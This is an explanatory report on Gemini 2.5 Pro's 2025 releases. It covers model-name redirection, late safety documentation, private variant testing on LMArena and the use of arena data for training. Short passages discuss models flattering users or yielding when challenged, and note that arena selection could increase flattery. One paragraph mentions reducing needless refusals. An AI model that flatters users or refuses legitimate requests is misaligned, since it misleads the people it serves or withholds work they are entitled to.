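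Developers choose a model by putting its name in each request to Google's servers. Kilpatrick wrote in the announcement that the March name now pointed to the May version, so developers did not need to change anything. A program that requested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 therefore got a different model from the one its developer had tested. Willison (2025), in a blog post on *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, objected that a name with a clear date in it should not start pointing to a new model.

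The main complaint, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, appeared on Google's developer forum. Its author accepted that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change without notice, but argued that a date in a model's name implies a fixed version, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who tested "03-25" after the switch would unknowingly publish results for another model. Other users replied that "preview" already meant unstable. The author called the redirection silent, which is only partly fair, because Google gave no advance warning but disclosed the change the same day.

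Some of the reported failures occurred because the model reached its output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a "thinking" model, which generates hidden reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning counts towards the limit. One user posted the record of a request with 8,920 input tokens and 17,112 tokens in total, so the model had used 8,192 tokens, exactly the default limit. Another user fixed a broken application by raising the limit to about 32,000. Users also reported that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes.

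Raising a limit would not fix the reported loss of quality with long inputs. The user who complained pointed to a public test of recall from long fiction, on which the March version had scored 90% with 120,000 tokens of text. After the switch, the model served under the redirected March name scored about the same as the May version, while the model under an experimental March name that Google had not redirected kept its much higher score. This is better evidence than most of the thread, because it compares the two models on one test. Users also found the original on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. When they sent identical requests to the March and May names there, with randomness set as low as possible, the outputs were clearly different.

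On the discussion site Hacker News, the user arnaudsm counted ten of twelve benchmarks on which the May version was worse than the March one. Another user replied that it was slightly worse on everything except LiveCodeBench. But at least one user thought that the writing had improved and that the model followed instructions properly. Techzine reported that a developer whose app handles sensitive material for people seeking help had asked Google to restore the content settings the app had relied on. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but had not yet explained the change.

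Several users missed the March version because it had disagreed with them. The user who wrote the complaint recalled disputing an answer and expecting the usual apology, but the model held its position and turned out to be right. Another user blamed the later change on tuning to popular taste: "Humans always pick the feedback that makes em feel good". These users were already angry about the switch, and they were recalling individual conversations, not comparing how often each version gave way on the same prompts. Holding firm can also be a fault, as when one person quoted by Mowshowitz challenged the March version over a story in which a watchmaker consults its staff astrophysicists, and the model insisted that this was realistic.

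If the users' memories are accurate, the March version, which had the 40-point lead, flattered them least, so Google did not need flattery to come first that month. Arena voters did not share the developers' disappointment with the May version, which probably scored slightly higher than its predecessor. The two groups were judging different things, since Arena conversations are mostly short and the developers complained about very long documents, slow responses and programs that had stopped working.

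According to the thread's title, Google responded formally after eight days. A user who praised the June version still wrote that Google had not clarified whether developers could rely on its model names. Google later also redirected the May version's name, which now leads to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*. The customer who had asked considered the output inferior.

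### The June version and "style and structure"

On 5 June Google announced a third version that scored 1470 on the main arena, a gain of 24 points, and 1443 on the web development leaderboard, a gain of 35. A 24-point lead means winning about 53.4% of decisive votes, and a 35-point lead about 55%.

Google also wrote that it had responded to feedback on the previous version by "improving its style and structure", and that the model could be "more creative with better-formatted responses". These style changes were part of the same update, so they may have contributed to the 24 points, but Google did not attribute the points to them or give a figure for their effect in the announcement.

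The style-control weights that LMSYS published in 2024 allow a rough estimate of how many points such changes could add. At equal length, a typical advantage in lists, headings and bold text together added about 12 points, so better formatting alone would explain about half of the 24-point gain. With the spread assumed in the earlier worked example, answers about 45% longer would add all 24 points without any other improvement. Google did not publish the average length of either version's answers, so the announcement does not show whether this happened.

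The calculation also assumes that 1470 was an arena score without style control. If the arena had already made style control its default by June, the score excluded most of the effect of length and formatting, and the gain must have come from content, tone or some other quality.

Accuracy also improved a little over the spring. Google's reported results rose from 84.0% for the March version to 86.4% for the stable model on GPQA Diamond, from 18.8% to 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 52.9% to 54.0% on SimpleQA. The GPQA gain is about five more correct answers. Since users had found the May version slightly worse than March's on most tests, the improvement from May to June was probably larger than the gain since March. A 24-point gain on LMArena is small enough that either capability or style could explain it.

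Forum users again disagreed about the June version. One found it better than the March original. Another, who used it for academic and legal texts, wrote that it scored higher on benchmarks than the May version but left facts and references out of its summaries.

### The arena score in Google's technical report

The first figure in Google's technical report on the finished models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), plots each model's price against its arena score, which represents performance. According to the caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than 120 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

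In the section on post-training, Google says it improved the data for its examples of good answers, its reward models and its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and used Gemini to help check quality. It also used more computing power for reinforcement learning and put more weight on two kinds of reward. Verifiable rewards depend on an outcome that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. In model-based generative rewards, a language model assesses the answer. Google again cites the arena, as notable evidence of progress. Pro gained 122 points and Flash 111 over their 1.5 counterparts, which corresponds to winning about 66.9% and 65.5% of decisive votes against the older models.

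Google's other tests recorded far larger changes:

| Measure | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 58.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% | 82.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 17.5% | 88.0% | 14.7% | 72.0% |
| HiddenMath-Hard | 44.3% | 80.5% | 36.8% | 75.5% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 16.9% | 82.2% | 2.8% | 56.7% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 54.0% | 8.6% | 26.9% |

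Google keeps the HiddenMath-Hard questions private, so leaked questions from public tests cannot explain that rise. On competition mathematics, Pro went from failing most problems to solving nearly nine in ten, yet the old model would still win about a third of arena votes against the new one. Both models can presumably handle many arena requests, so voters choose between them by taste. On the web development leaderboard, where voters judge a working page, Google reports a gain of more than 500 points, which corresponds to winning about 95% of decisive votes against the old model. Improvements this large are a good argument that Google's arena gain over the 1.5 generation came from better models.

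Part of that gain may also come from how the models respond to requests. Google writes that the 2.5 models improved "dramatically on helpfulness and general tone", meaning that they give safe answers without obstructing legitimate uses or lecturing people. Fewer needless refusals would probably win votes and also help users. Reducing refusals is different from flattering users, which Google does not discuss in its account of post-training.

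Google reports the arena gain as a result, much as it reports results in mathematics and code, which does not show that it trained the model towards the arena. To do that, Google would have to reward answers for predicted arena votes, or choose between training methods by their arena results. The report does not say that Google did either. It says that the post-training data included human preferences, but not who supplied them.

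Elsewhere in the report, Google names three public benchmarks for long inputs that it targeted when "hill-climbing", which means making repeated changes and keeping those that raise a score. The arena is not among them, which is some evidence, though not proof, that Google did not target it. But Google also cites the arena score as evidence that its post-training had improved, so it treats the score as a measure of success for that work. This gives it a reason to keep the methods that voters like, even if no arena votes enter the training data.

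### The delayed model card

Google promoted the March version's first place on LMArena on the day of release but did not publish a model card until 16 April, 22 days later. Critics of the delay cited both the White House pledge of 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at an international summit in 2024.

Google's head of product for Gemini defended the company to TechCrunch on 3 April by saying that the release was experimental, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The argument has some basis. Google's technical report describes trying changes to its training and testing a small number of experimental models with users while developing Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card from March would have described a version that Google replaced six weeks later.

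The argument became harder to defend on 4 April, when Google began charging for the model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the paid version had usage limits high enough for applications with many users, while the free version kept the experimental label and lower limits. Google therefore sold access for 12 days before it published the card. It had planned to charge since launch day, when Kilpatrick said in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that this would be the first experimental model with billing and higher limits.

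Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called Gemini 2.5 Pro the most significant release without any safety information that its author could think of. Thomas Woodside, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that Anthropic had measured a 2.1-fold uplift on its tests of biological work and treated anything below 2.8 as acceptable. He argued that if Google used similar limits, Gemini might already have exceeded them, and outsiders had no way to know. Mowshowitz suspected incompetence rather than concealment, and thought Google was also harming its own marketing.

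Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six pages of documentation Google published in April "meager" and found their lateness worrying. Google replied that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family", which Bankston feared might leave specially tuned versions without separate results. Google updated the card on the day it released the May version.

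In its technical report, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly more capable than earlier models in some dangerous areas but had not reached any of the "Critical Capability Levels", the thresholds in Google's own safety policy. The report's arena data date from 16 June, so this fuller account came at least 12 weeks after the public launch.

In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the 2024 commitments. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* names the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. PauseAI, which campaigns against the rapid development of AI, organized and published the letter. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, pointed out that other companies had also disclosed little. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as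 brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. The lawmakers asked Google to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Under that definition, Google would have to publish a safety report on the first day of an experimental release.

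## Private testing of Gemini variants, January to March 2025

Between January and March 2025, Google had at least ten unreleased models on LMArena under labels such as "enigma", "goblin" and "phantom", which did not appear in the public ranking. The count comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by a team mostly from the Canadian AI company Cohere. The team argued that Google, Meta and a few other companies could test many variants in private, publish only the best score and so rank higher than they would have with a single attempt.

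### How the researchers found the variants

The arena leaves private tests out of the voting data it releases, so the researchers collected their own. Their script opened about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and asked each model for its name and developer. The site shows the two models' labels only after a vote, so the script then voted. To avoid distorting the ranking, the researchers relied on the arena to discard battles in which a model reveals its identity. As a second precaution, the script asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

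The researchers assigned a model with an unfamiliar label to a company if its answers consistently named that company. They attributed 64 private models to ten providers and could not identify the provider of another 14. On the main text arena, Meta had 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The researchers attributed none to Anthropic or a university lab.

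A model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The arena's operators were testing their own "routers", programs that pass each prompt to another company's model, and the routers' replies identified them as ChatGPT or as trained by Google. The researchers recognized the routers by their labels and corrected the attributions, but they could not do this for a model with an uninformative label. They acknowledged that some attributions might be wrong.

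The attributions to Google are fairly secure. The ten labels attributed to Google produced 985 recorded answers that pointed to the company. Only four of those came from "nebula", but other sources show that this label was the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

TechCrunch's first report quoted a Google DeepMind engineer who called part of the study inaccurate. According to the correction in that article, *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark*, the engineer did not deny that Google had sent ten models and objected only that the team behind Gemma, Google's family of open models, had sent just one. Hemmadi (2025), in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, reported that Cohere's research arm also corrected its figures for Google after publication. The May 2025 version of the study attributes one of the ten, "zizou-10", to Gemma, which leaves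 nine probable Gemini variants.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* later that year. The abstract of the conference version still gives the figure of 27 variants but attributes it to "one provider" and does not name Meta or Google.

### What ten labels say about Google's releases

Google may have tested the ten private variants for several releases rather than one. The researchers' list of public Google models from the same weeks includes four Gemini releases with dates between 21 January and 25 March in their names, and the new Gemma 3. If the ten variants were candidates for those five releases, Google tested an average of two per release, though the split may have been uneven. Some of the 14 unplaced models may also have been Google's. The number of candidates for the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro is unknown.

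Google's variants got a lot of exposure. In the sample from 31 January, enigma took part in 52 of 152 battles and goblin in 36. If the two never met, 58% of that day's sampled battles included one of them. By comparison, Gemini-Exp-1206, which had led the public ranking in December, took part in 7% of the battles sampled on 17 January. A variant that appears this often quickly collects enough votes for a precise score, along with conversations that its maker can use for training.

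The researchers suspected that companies had been testing variants in parallel well before January. They cited Gemini-Exp-1114 and Gemini-Exp-1121, which reached first place a week apart in November 2024. Because new models take so long to develop, they thought one company was unlikely to do this without testing several variants at once.

That argument is stronger for new models than for checkpoints, which a company can save days apart during the same training run. But Exp-1121 already had enough votes to tie for first on its release day, so Google must have submitted it earlier, perhaps while Exp-1114 was still new to the ranking. The two tests could plausibly have overlapped. That overlap would not show that Google hid a weaker variant, because Google released both checkpoints, including the one that scored 20 points lower.

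### Cohere's stake in the result

Cohere competes with Google and has models in the ranking. Hemmadi reported that eight of the study's 13 authors were affiliated with Cohere or its research arm, and that the company's latest model, Command A, ranked 19th. A Cohere co-founder had earlier said that the arena does not show whether a model suits businesses, which are Cohere's market. The Decoder noted that the practices the study describes may particularly disadvantage Cohere against larger American companies.

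The researchers disclosed this interest. They wrote that the project began when Cohere's open model Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. When they asked the arena's operators about it in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several variants privately. Cohere then submitted its own private variants for the study. The other five authors came from universities and a non-profit institute.

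Cohere's interest is a good reason to examine how the researchers interpreted their data. It matters less for the counts, because the researchers published every label with the number of answers supporting it and invited companies to correct mistakes.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

If ten people each toss a fair coin 100 times, the highest result will average about 58 heads, but the person who got it should expect 50 in the next 100 tosses. Similarly, when a company keeps the highest of several arena scores, that score tends to be inflated by luck.

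The study proves this for any kind of random variation. Let F(x) be the chance that one measured score falls below x. The chance that N independent scores all fall below x is F(x)^N, which is smaller. The best score is therefore higher on average than a single score, by

E[best of N] − E[single score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

The difference is positive whenever there are at least two scores and they vary at all.

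Its size depends on how much the scores vary. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, the researchers put the standard deviation of the random error after n votes at

noise = 347.4 / √n

This gives noise of 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The study estimates that if all N variants are equally good, the gain from picking the highest score is the noise multiplied by √(2 ln N). For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, that is 17.7 points. This is somewhat too high, because the formula is an upper limit. The highest of 50 normally distributed scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, not the 2.80 given by the formula, so the expected gain is about 14 points.

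Private variants usually differ because developers change the training data or settings between them, so the researchers also simulated variants with different true scores, averaging 1200. In the main text of their May 2025 version, 20 variants raise the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary box, ten variants raise it by about 100. These results are incompatible, since fewer variants cannot produce a larger gain under the same assumptions. The 100 is probably left over from the first version, because the arena's operators objected to a claim of "100+ points" and described a different simulation. The appendix also gives 50, so 50 is the better figure.

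Even the 50-point gain depends on how much the variants differ. If each had 3,000 votes, their true scores would need a standard deviation of about 26 points to produce it. The researchers could not check whether Google's private variants differed this much because they had no access to their scores. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker could test several variants while the competitor submitted only one. The simulation shows that this can happen when the families are close in strength, but not that it happened with Gemini.

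### Two live tests

The researchers tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the arena's operators that they were the same. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both good enough in Cohere's internal tests to be candidates for release.

| Model | Variants | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked between them |
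|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B | Identical copies | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 4 |
| Aya Vision 32B | Different versions | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 9 |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which are slightly asymmetric around each score. Intervals this wide correspond to roughly 1,000 votes per model. With so few votes, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so the first result is ordinary sampling error. Even so, a company that published only the score of 1069 would have moved up four places with the same model.

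The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance. Although their intervals overlap slightly, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time if the versions were equally good. But the researchers call the two scores the "extreme ends" of what they obtained, so the gap may be unusually wide. One pair of models is also too few to establish how much release candidates usually differ, at Cohere or at Google.

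### The arena's reply

The arena's operators rejected most of the study. Ion Stoica, a co-founder and Berkeley professor, told TechCrunch that it contained "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". Arena then published a claim-by-claim reply, in which it also called some of the recommendations constructive.

Arena said that any company could submit as many public and private variants as the site could handle, and that large companies submitted more models because they developed more. It had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The study lists only six for Cohere between January and March. Cohere may have submitted the other three in April, but if the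 script missed them, it may also have missed some of Google's variants.

Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere's research arm, told TechCrunch that only a handful of companies had learned that private testing was available. Arena's reply partly supports her, because Arena promised that a future policy would state explicitly that every company may test multiple variants. The 2024 policy evidently covered unreleased models but did not make clear that a company could enter ten of them. Cohere had been submitting models since March 2024 and says it found out from a conversation eight months later. But the nine Cohere tests suggest that a company could get access if it asked.

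Arena also disputed the size of the effect. It said the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily, so the gain reflected that choice rather than the arena's votes. Arena estimated that private testing raises a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. This is close to the 14 points calculated above for 50 identical variants, so the two sides roughly agree about how much luck can add.

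If the arena keeps the private votes in the total, new votes only gradually reduce the overstatement from that luck. An 11-point overstatement based on 3,000 private votes would fall to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000. Companies announce first-place rankings on launch day, when the overstatement is largest. Until the spring of 2025, the arena published a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so a launch score could come entirely from private votes.

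Arena said that the overlapping intervals for the identical copies showed normal statistical variation, and that the researchers had left the intervals out even though Arena had supplied them. The May version includes them. Arena also gives the lower score as 1054, not 1052, but this doesn't affect the argument. Arena is right that the two scores are compatible with equal quality, but the researchers had presented the test as a minimum estimate of what a second attempt can gain, and a second attempt can replace an unlucky first score.

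The researchers respond in the appendix of the May version. They accept that the gain disappears with enough votes if all the variants are identical, but consider that case unrealistic. If the variants differ in true arena score, they argue, the one with the highest measured score will usually be more popular with voters than the average variant, no matter how many votes come in. They call this lasting effect a selection bias.

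Arena describes the same lasting gain as a benefit. It argues that only a better model can produce a substantial increase, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. In a post that Hemmadi quotes, the operators said private tests help developers learn "which variant our community likes best". Both descriptions are partly correct. The published score can accurately reflect what voters think of the chosen variant, but a company that tests many variants has more chances to find one voters like than a competitor that tests one.

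### How much of the gain is luck

Suppose a company tests ten variants whose true arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. These figures are for illustration and do not come from Google. The noise is 6.3 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of

√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points

The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should measure about 32 points above the average variant. That gain divides between true differences and luck in proportion to their variances, which are 400 and 40. About 29 points are a real advantage with arena voters and about 3 are luck. With other numbers of variants, the same calculation gives:

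| Variants tested | Measured gain | Real advantage with voters | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Testing ten variants instead of one adds 32 points, and testing 50 adds another 15. If Google tested about two candidates per release, its expected gain under these assumptions would be about 12 points.

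The result also depends on how much the variants differ. If the standard deviation of their true scores were 5 points instead of 20, the highest-scoring of ten would measure about 12 points above average, and nearly 8 of those points would be luck. Private testing therefore mainly produces a lucky score when the variants are near-copies, but if they differ substantially, it mainly finds a model that voters prefer.

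In the main example, new votes remove the 3 points that came from luck, leaving the chosen variant 29 points ahead of the average one. It would win about 54% of decisive votes between the two. Whether that makes it a better model for users depends on why voters prefer it.

In a hypothetical case, the variants differ independently in useful quality, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and in superficial appeal, such as padding, with a standard deviation of 12. The combined standard deviation is still 20, because 16² + 12² = 20². Choosing the variant with the highest arena score would then raise useful quality by about 19 points and superficial appeal by about 11. If voters reward flattery, selection could increase it in the same way, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

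The researchers explain that a company often finishes development with several versions that are about equally good overall but have different strengths. It may choose the one with a clear lead on the arena and give up some ability that arena visitors rarely test. This can happen without the company training on arena data or hiding a bad model.

Google's strongest defence is that testing candidates with the public before choosing one is normal product development. Arena voters are real people making their own requests, so their preferences are relevant evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well on tests that did not involve votes. But Hemmadi quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher who was not involved in the study. Karpathy considered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 "top tier" in his own use, yet it ranked very low on the arena. This is one expert's experience, but it suggests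 that arena voters can undervalue a model that suits demanding users.

### Whether luck could explain Google's first places

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) take a different approach. They developed a test for determining how many variants a company could have tried privately before chance could plausibly explain its published lead. The test assumes that none of the company's variants is truly better than a particular competitor, then calculates how large a lead the best variant could get by chance. The more variants there are, the larger the published lead must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

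Variants of the same model are often alike, so each one adds less chance of a lucky high score than an independent model would. Under a range of assumptions about this similarity, Yang and Chen found that 27 related variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. They took the number 27 from Meta's tests but did not estimate how similar Meta's models were. Outsiders cannot measure the similarity of models they have never seen, so the method gives a range of answers for each lead rather than a single corrected score.

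This discount for similarity may be smaller on the arena. Yang and Chen mainly study benchmarks on which every model answers the same questions, so related models tend to get lucky or unlucky on the same ones. Arena variants get different prompts from different visitors, so chance affects their scores more independently, even when the models are similar.

For comparison, Yang and Chen use the Bonferroni correction, a simple and cautious rule that needs no assumption about similarity. It divides the accepted risk of a false result by the number of attempts. With a 5% risk and ten attempts, a lead counts only if the probability of getting one at least that large by chance is below 0.5%.

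Google's lead with the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro passes this test. If the model and its closest competitor each had only 2,000 votes, the minimum for a published score at the time, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores would be about 11 points. Google's 40-point lead is more than three and a half times that, and chance alone would produce a lead that large about once in 7,000 tries. The lead would still pass if Google had tried 300 variants. Google may have selected a variant that voters particularly liked, but it almost certainly did not reach first place that month through luck.

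The narrower leads of 2024 are less secure. Gemini-Exp-1206 reportedly led ChatGPT-4o by 13 points in December, with about 5,000 votes against almost 22,000. The standard deviation of that difference is about 5.4 points, so the lead would pass the same test if Google had tried up to six variants, but not if it had tried ten. The number of variants Google tested before that release is unknown. A lead that fails the test could still be real, but luck would also be a reasonable explanation.

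Small leads can be uncertain even without private testing. Yang and Chen applied an ordinary statistical test to 394 claims that one model ranked above the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions. Only three claims passed, even with no adjustment for hidden variants.

### What the rules allow now

In its spring 2025 reply, Arena promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Google tested ten variants over three months, so the label would not have applied.

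The policy LMArena (2025) adopted in September went further. If a company tests a model anonymously and then releases it, the arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, no matter how many other variants the company tested. The policy does not specify how many votes are enough. It explicitly allows every company to test multiple variants before a release, as long as the site has capacity.

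An unreleased model stays on the arena until its score is stable or the company withdraws it. The arena then gives the results to the company and removes the model. At least one of the two models in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

The preliminary label warns readers that a new score may partly reflect luck, but the rules still allow companies to keep the scores of rejected variants private. Cohere had recommended that the arena permanently publish every score and limit each company to about three private variants at a time. In the example above, choosing from three variants instead of ten would lower the expected gain from 32 points to 18. The arena's operators rejected the proposal to publish every score. According to TechCrunch, they said it "makes no sense" to show results for models the public could not use.

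That objection has some force, since nobody outside the company could check or use an unavailable model's score. But the arena could publish the number of variants a company tested without publishing their scores. Readers could then use a method like Yang and Chen's to judge whether a narrow lead was likely to be luck. The September policy does not require this disclosure.

### The arena's customers

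The arena has a commercial reason not to limit private variants or require developers to publish all scores, since these rules would restrict the developers that buy its evaluations. It also has a reason to be strict, because developers would gain little from a high rank that nobody trusted.

Google ran its tests from January to March 2025, before the arena became a company in April, so the new company's sales of evaluations cannot explain why Google had access to private testing. It is unclear how much of the arena's income now comes from Google or any other company in the ranking.

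## Arena conversations as training data

A company that tests models on the arena gets scores and also conversations that it can train on. Google's models answered roughly a million arena prompts between January 2024 and the spring of 2025. Google has said it used public arena prompts to train Gemma 2, one of its open models, but it is not known whether Google trained Gemini on arena conversations.

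### What a company receives

Most commercial models run on their developer's servers, and the arena sends them visitors' prompts through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer therefore receives every prompt its models answer. It does not receive the votes through the API, because visitors cast them afterwards on the arena's site.

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, developers can also request 20% of the arena battles that involved their models, including the votes. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have no other source of arena data apart from public datasets. Cohere obtained 43,729 battles by request for the year to March 2025, while its own servers logged 567,319 arena entries between November 2024 and April 2025, for a slightly different set of models.

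Private tests are another source of data. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 says that the arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers "to help them improve their models", after removing personal information. It does not specify how much data the arena shares or whether this includes votes. It also postdates Google's tests of January to March 2025, so it does not establish what the arena gave Google then. The prompts would have reached Google's servers in any case, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

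Votes are useful for training a reward model. A company that has only the prompts must generate answers and find a person or a model to judge them, but it still learns what arena visitors ask.

### How much went to Google

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. The estimate adds up each public model's battles by company, using the arena's published statistics from January 2024 onward rather than the companies' own records. The arena had collected about three million votes, and each vote involves two answers, so Google's share comes to roughly a million prompts.

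Google probably saw more than 19.2% of the different prompts, because each battle involves two models. If the arena had paired models at random, about 35% of battles (1 − 0.808²) would have included at least one Google model. The 19.2% estimate also leaves out private variants that never reached the public ranking and conversations where the visitor left without voting.

Arena objected to an early version of these figures, which put open-source models at 8.8%. It said this left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which have public weights but more restrictive licences, and that the correct figure for open models was 40.9%. The May 2025 version of the study lists the two groups separately, at 8.9% and 29.7%. Their total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

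The study also reports a maximum daily sampling rate of 34% for Google, which is the share of 152 sampled battles on 31 January 2025 that included the private variant "enigma". With so small a sample, the true rate that day could have been anywhere from about 27% to 42%. The 34% figure was also the highest among many models and days, so luck probably inflated it, as it inflates the winning score in best-of-N selection.

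Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It said the biggest companies often have several of the best models. Under the September 2025 policy, a public model's chance of selection also rises with the uncertainty of its score. Arena reweights the votes when it calculates the ranking so that frequent selection does not bias a model's score.

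The newness of Google's private variants explains the 34% better than strength alone. Four of these variants peaked above 20% of a day's battles, while Google's public models peaked at between 4.5% and 10.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also reached 34%, in a sample taken the day after its release, and the researchers note that the arena gives extra weight to new models, including private ones.

The researchers want the arena to return to a rule that its designers proposed in 2024, which chooses pairs of models only to make the scores more precise. If a pair has met n times and the estimate of its win rate has variance Σ, the chance of selecting that pair is proportional to

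√(Σ/n) − √(Σ/(n + 1))

At equal variance, a pair of models with 100 battles gets about 1,000 times the weight of a pair with 10,000, so Enigma would have received many battles under this rule too. But this rule stops favouring a model once its score is precise, whereas a rule that favours high scores keeps sending prompts to the leaders. If those prompts help in training, they also help the leaders stay ahead.

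### Why old prompts help with new votes

Visitors write their own prompts, which often repeat what others have asked. The researchers analysed 197,217 single-exchange conversations that reached Cohere's servers between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Including prompts with nearly the same meaning raised the figure to 9%. Repetition was higher within the same month, where removing duplicates shrank the data by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025.

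Exact repetition of prompts can add only a limited number of points to a model's arena score. Suppose that 7.3% of next month's votes fall on prompts a company has already seen, and that its model would normally win half its votes. If preparation raised its win rate on the repeated prompts to 60%, its score would rise by about 5 points. Even if it won all of them, its score would rise by only about 25. The arena now also filters out prompts that many visitors repeat, which further reduces the advantage.

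Knowing the kinds of requests visitors make is probably more useful than knowing the exact prompts. Arena visitors are disproportionately software developers, and they like puzzles such as counting the r's in "strawberry". In one published set of 33,000 arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix also changes over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A company with last month's prompts can see such changes much sooner than one that relies on public datasets.

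A company can use its knowledge of what arena visitors ask without training on their conversations. The researchers point out that it could adjust the proportions of its other training data to match those questions, or use a small sample of prompts as a pattern for artificial ones. They think companies probably do exploit their arena data because a high rank is so valuable, but they infer this from the incentives and have not observed any company's training.

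### A training experiment with arena data

To measure how useful arena data is for training, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model that Cohere uses for its Command models. The versions differed only in the share of training examples that came from arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version trained on about 166,000 example answers, without a reward model.

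The researchers then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the arena's team had selected from visitors' requests. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to see whether any improvement carried over to other tasks.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
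|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model trained without arena data had a win rate of 23.5% against Llama, while the model with the most arena data was about even with it, at 49.9%. The study's widely quoted "112%" gain is the relative increase between these two rates. Most of the improvement came with the first 30% of arena data, which raised the win rate to 42.7%. With 500 prompts, chance can shift a win rate by about four percentage points either way, so this first increase is secure, but the further rise to 49.9% is less certain.

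If human voters had produced these win rates, the total gain would be worth about 204 arena points, far more than the 122 points between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena objected that the experiment did not support a claim about gains on the arena itself, since ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, with no human votes.

The researchers had already defended their choice of test by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and arena rankings. But that correlation comes from models that companies trained in many different ways, and it may not hold for a model trained on data that closely resembles the test. A model can learn to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly without human visitors liking them as much. Arena is therefore right about the size of the gain.

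The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that training on arena conversations made a small model much better at answering arena-style prompts, as judged by an AI, but did not improve its academic knowledge. The model would likely do better with human voters too, but how much better is unknown. Part of the gain may also have come from the answers in the conversations rather than the prompts. Arena battles include answers from models much stronger than one with 7 billion parameters, and a small model can improve by imitating them. A company that sees only the prompts sent to its own servers does not get its competitors' answers.

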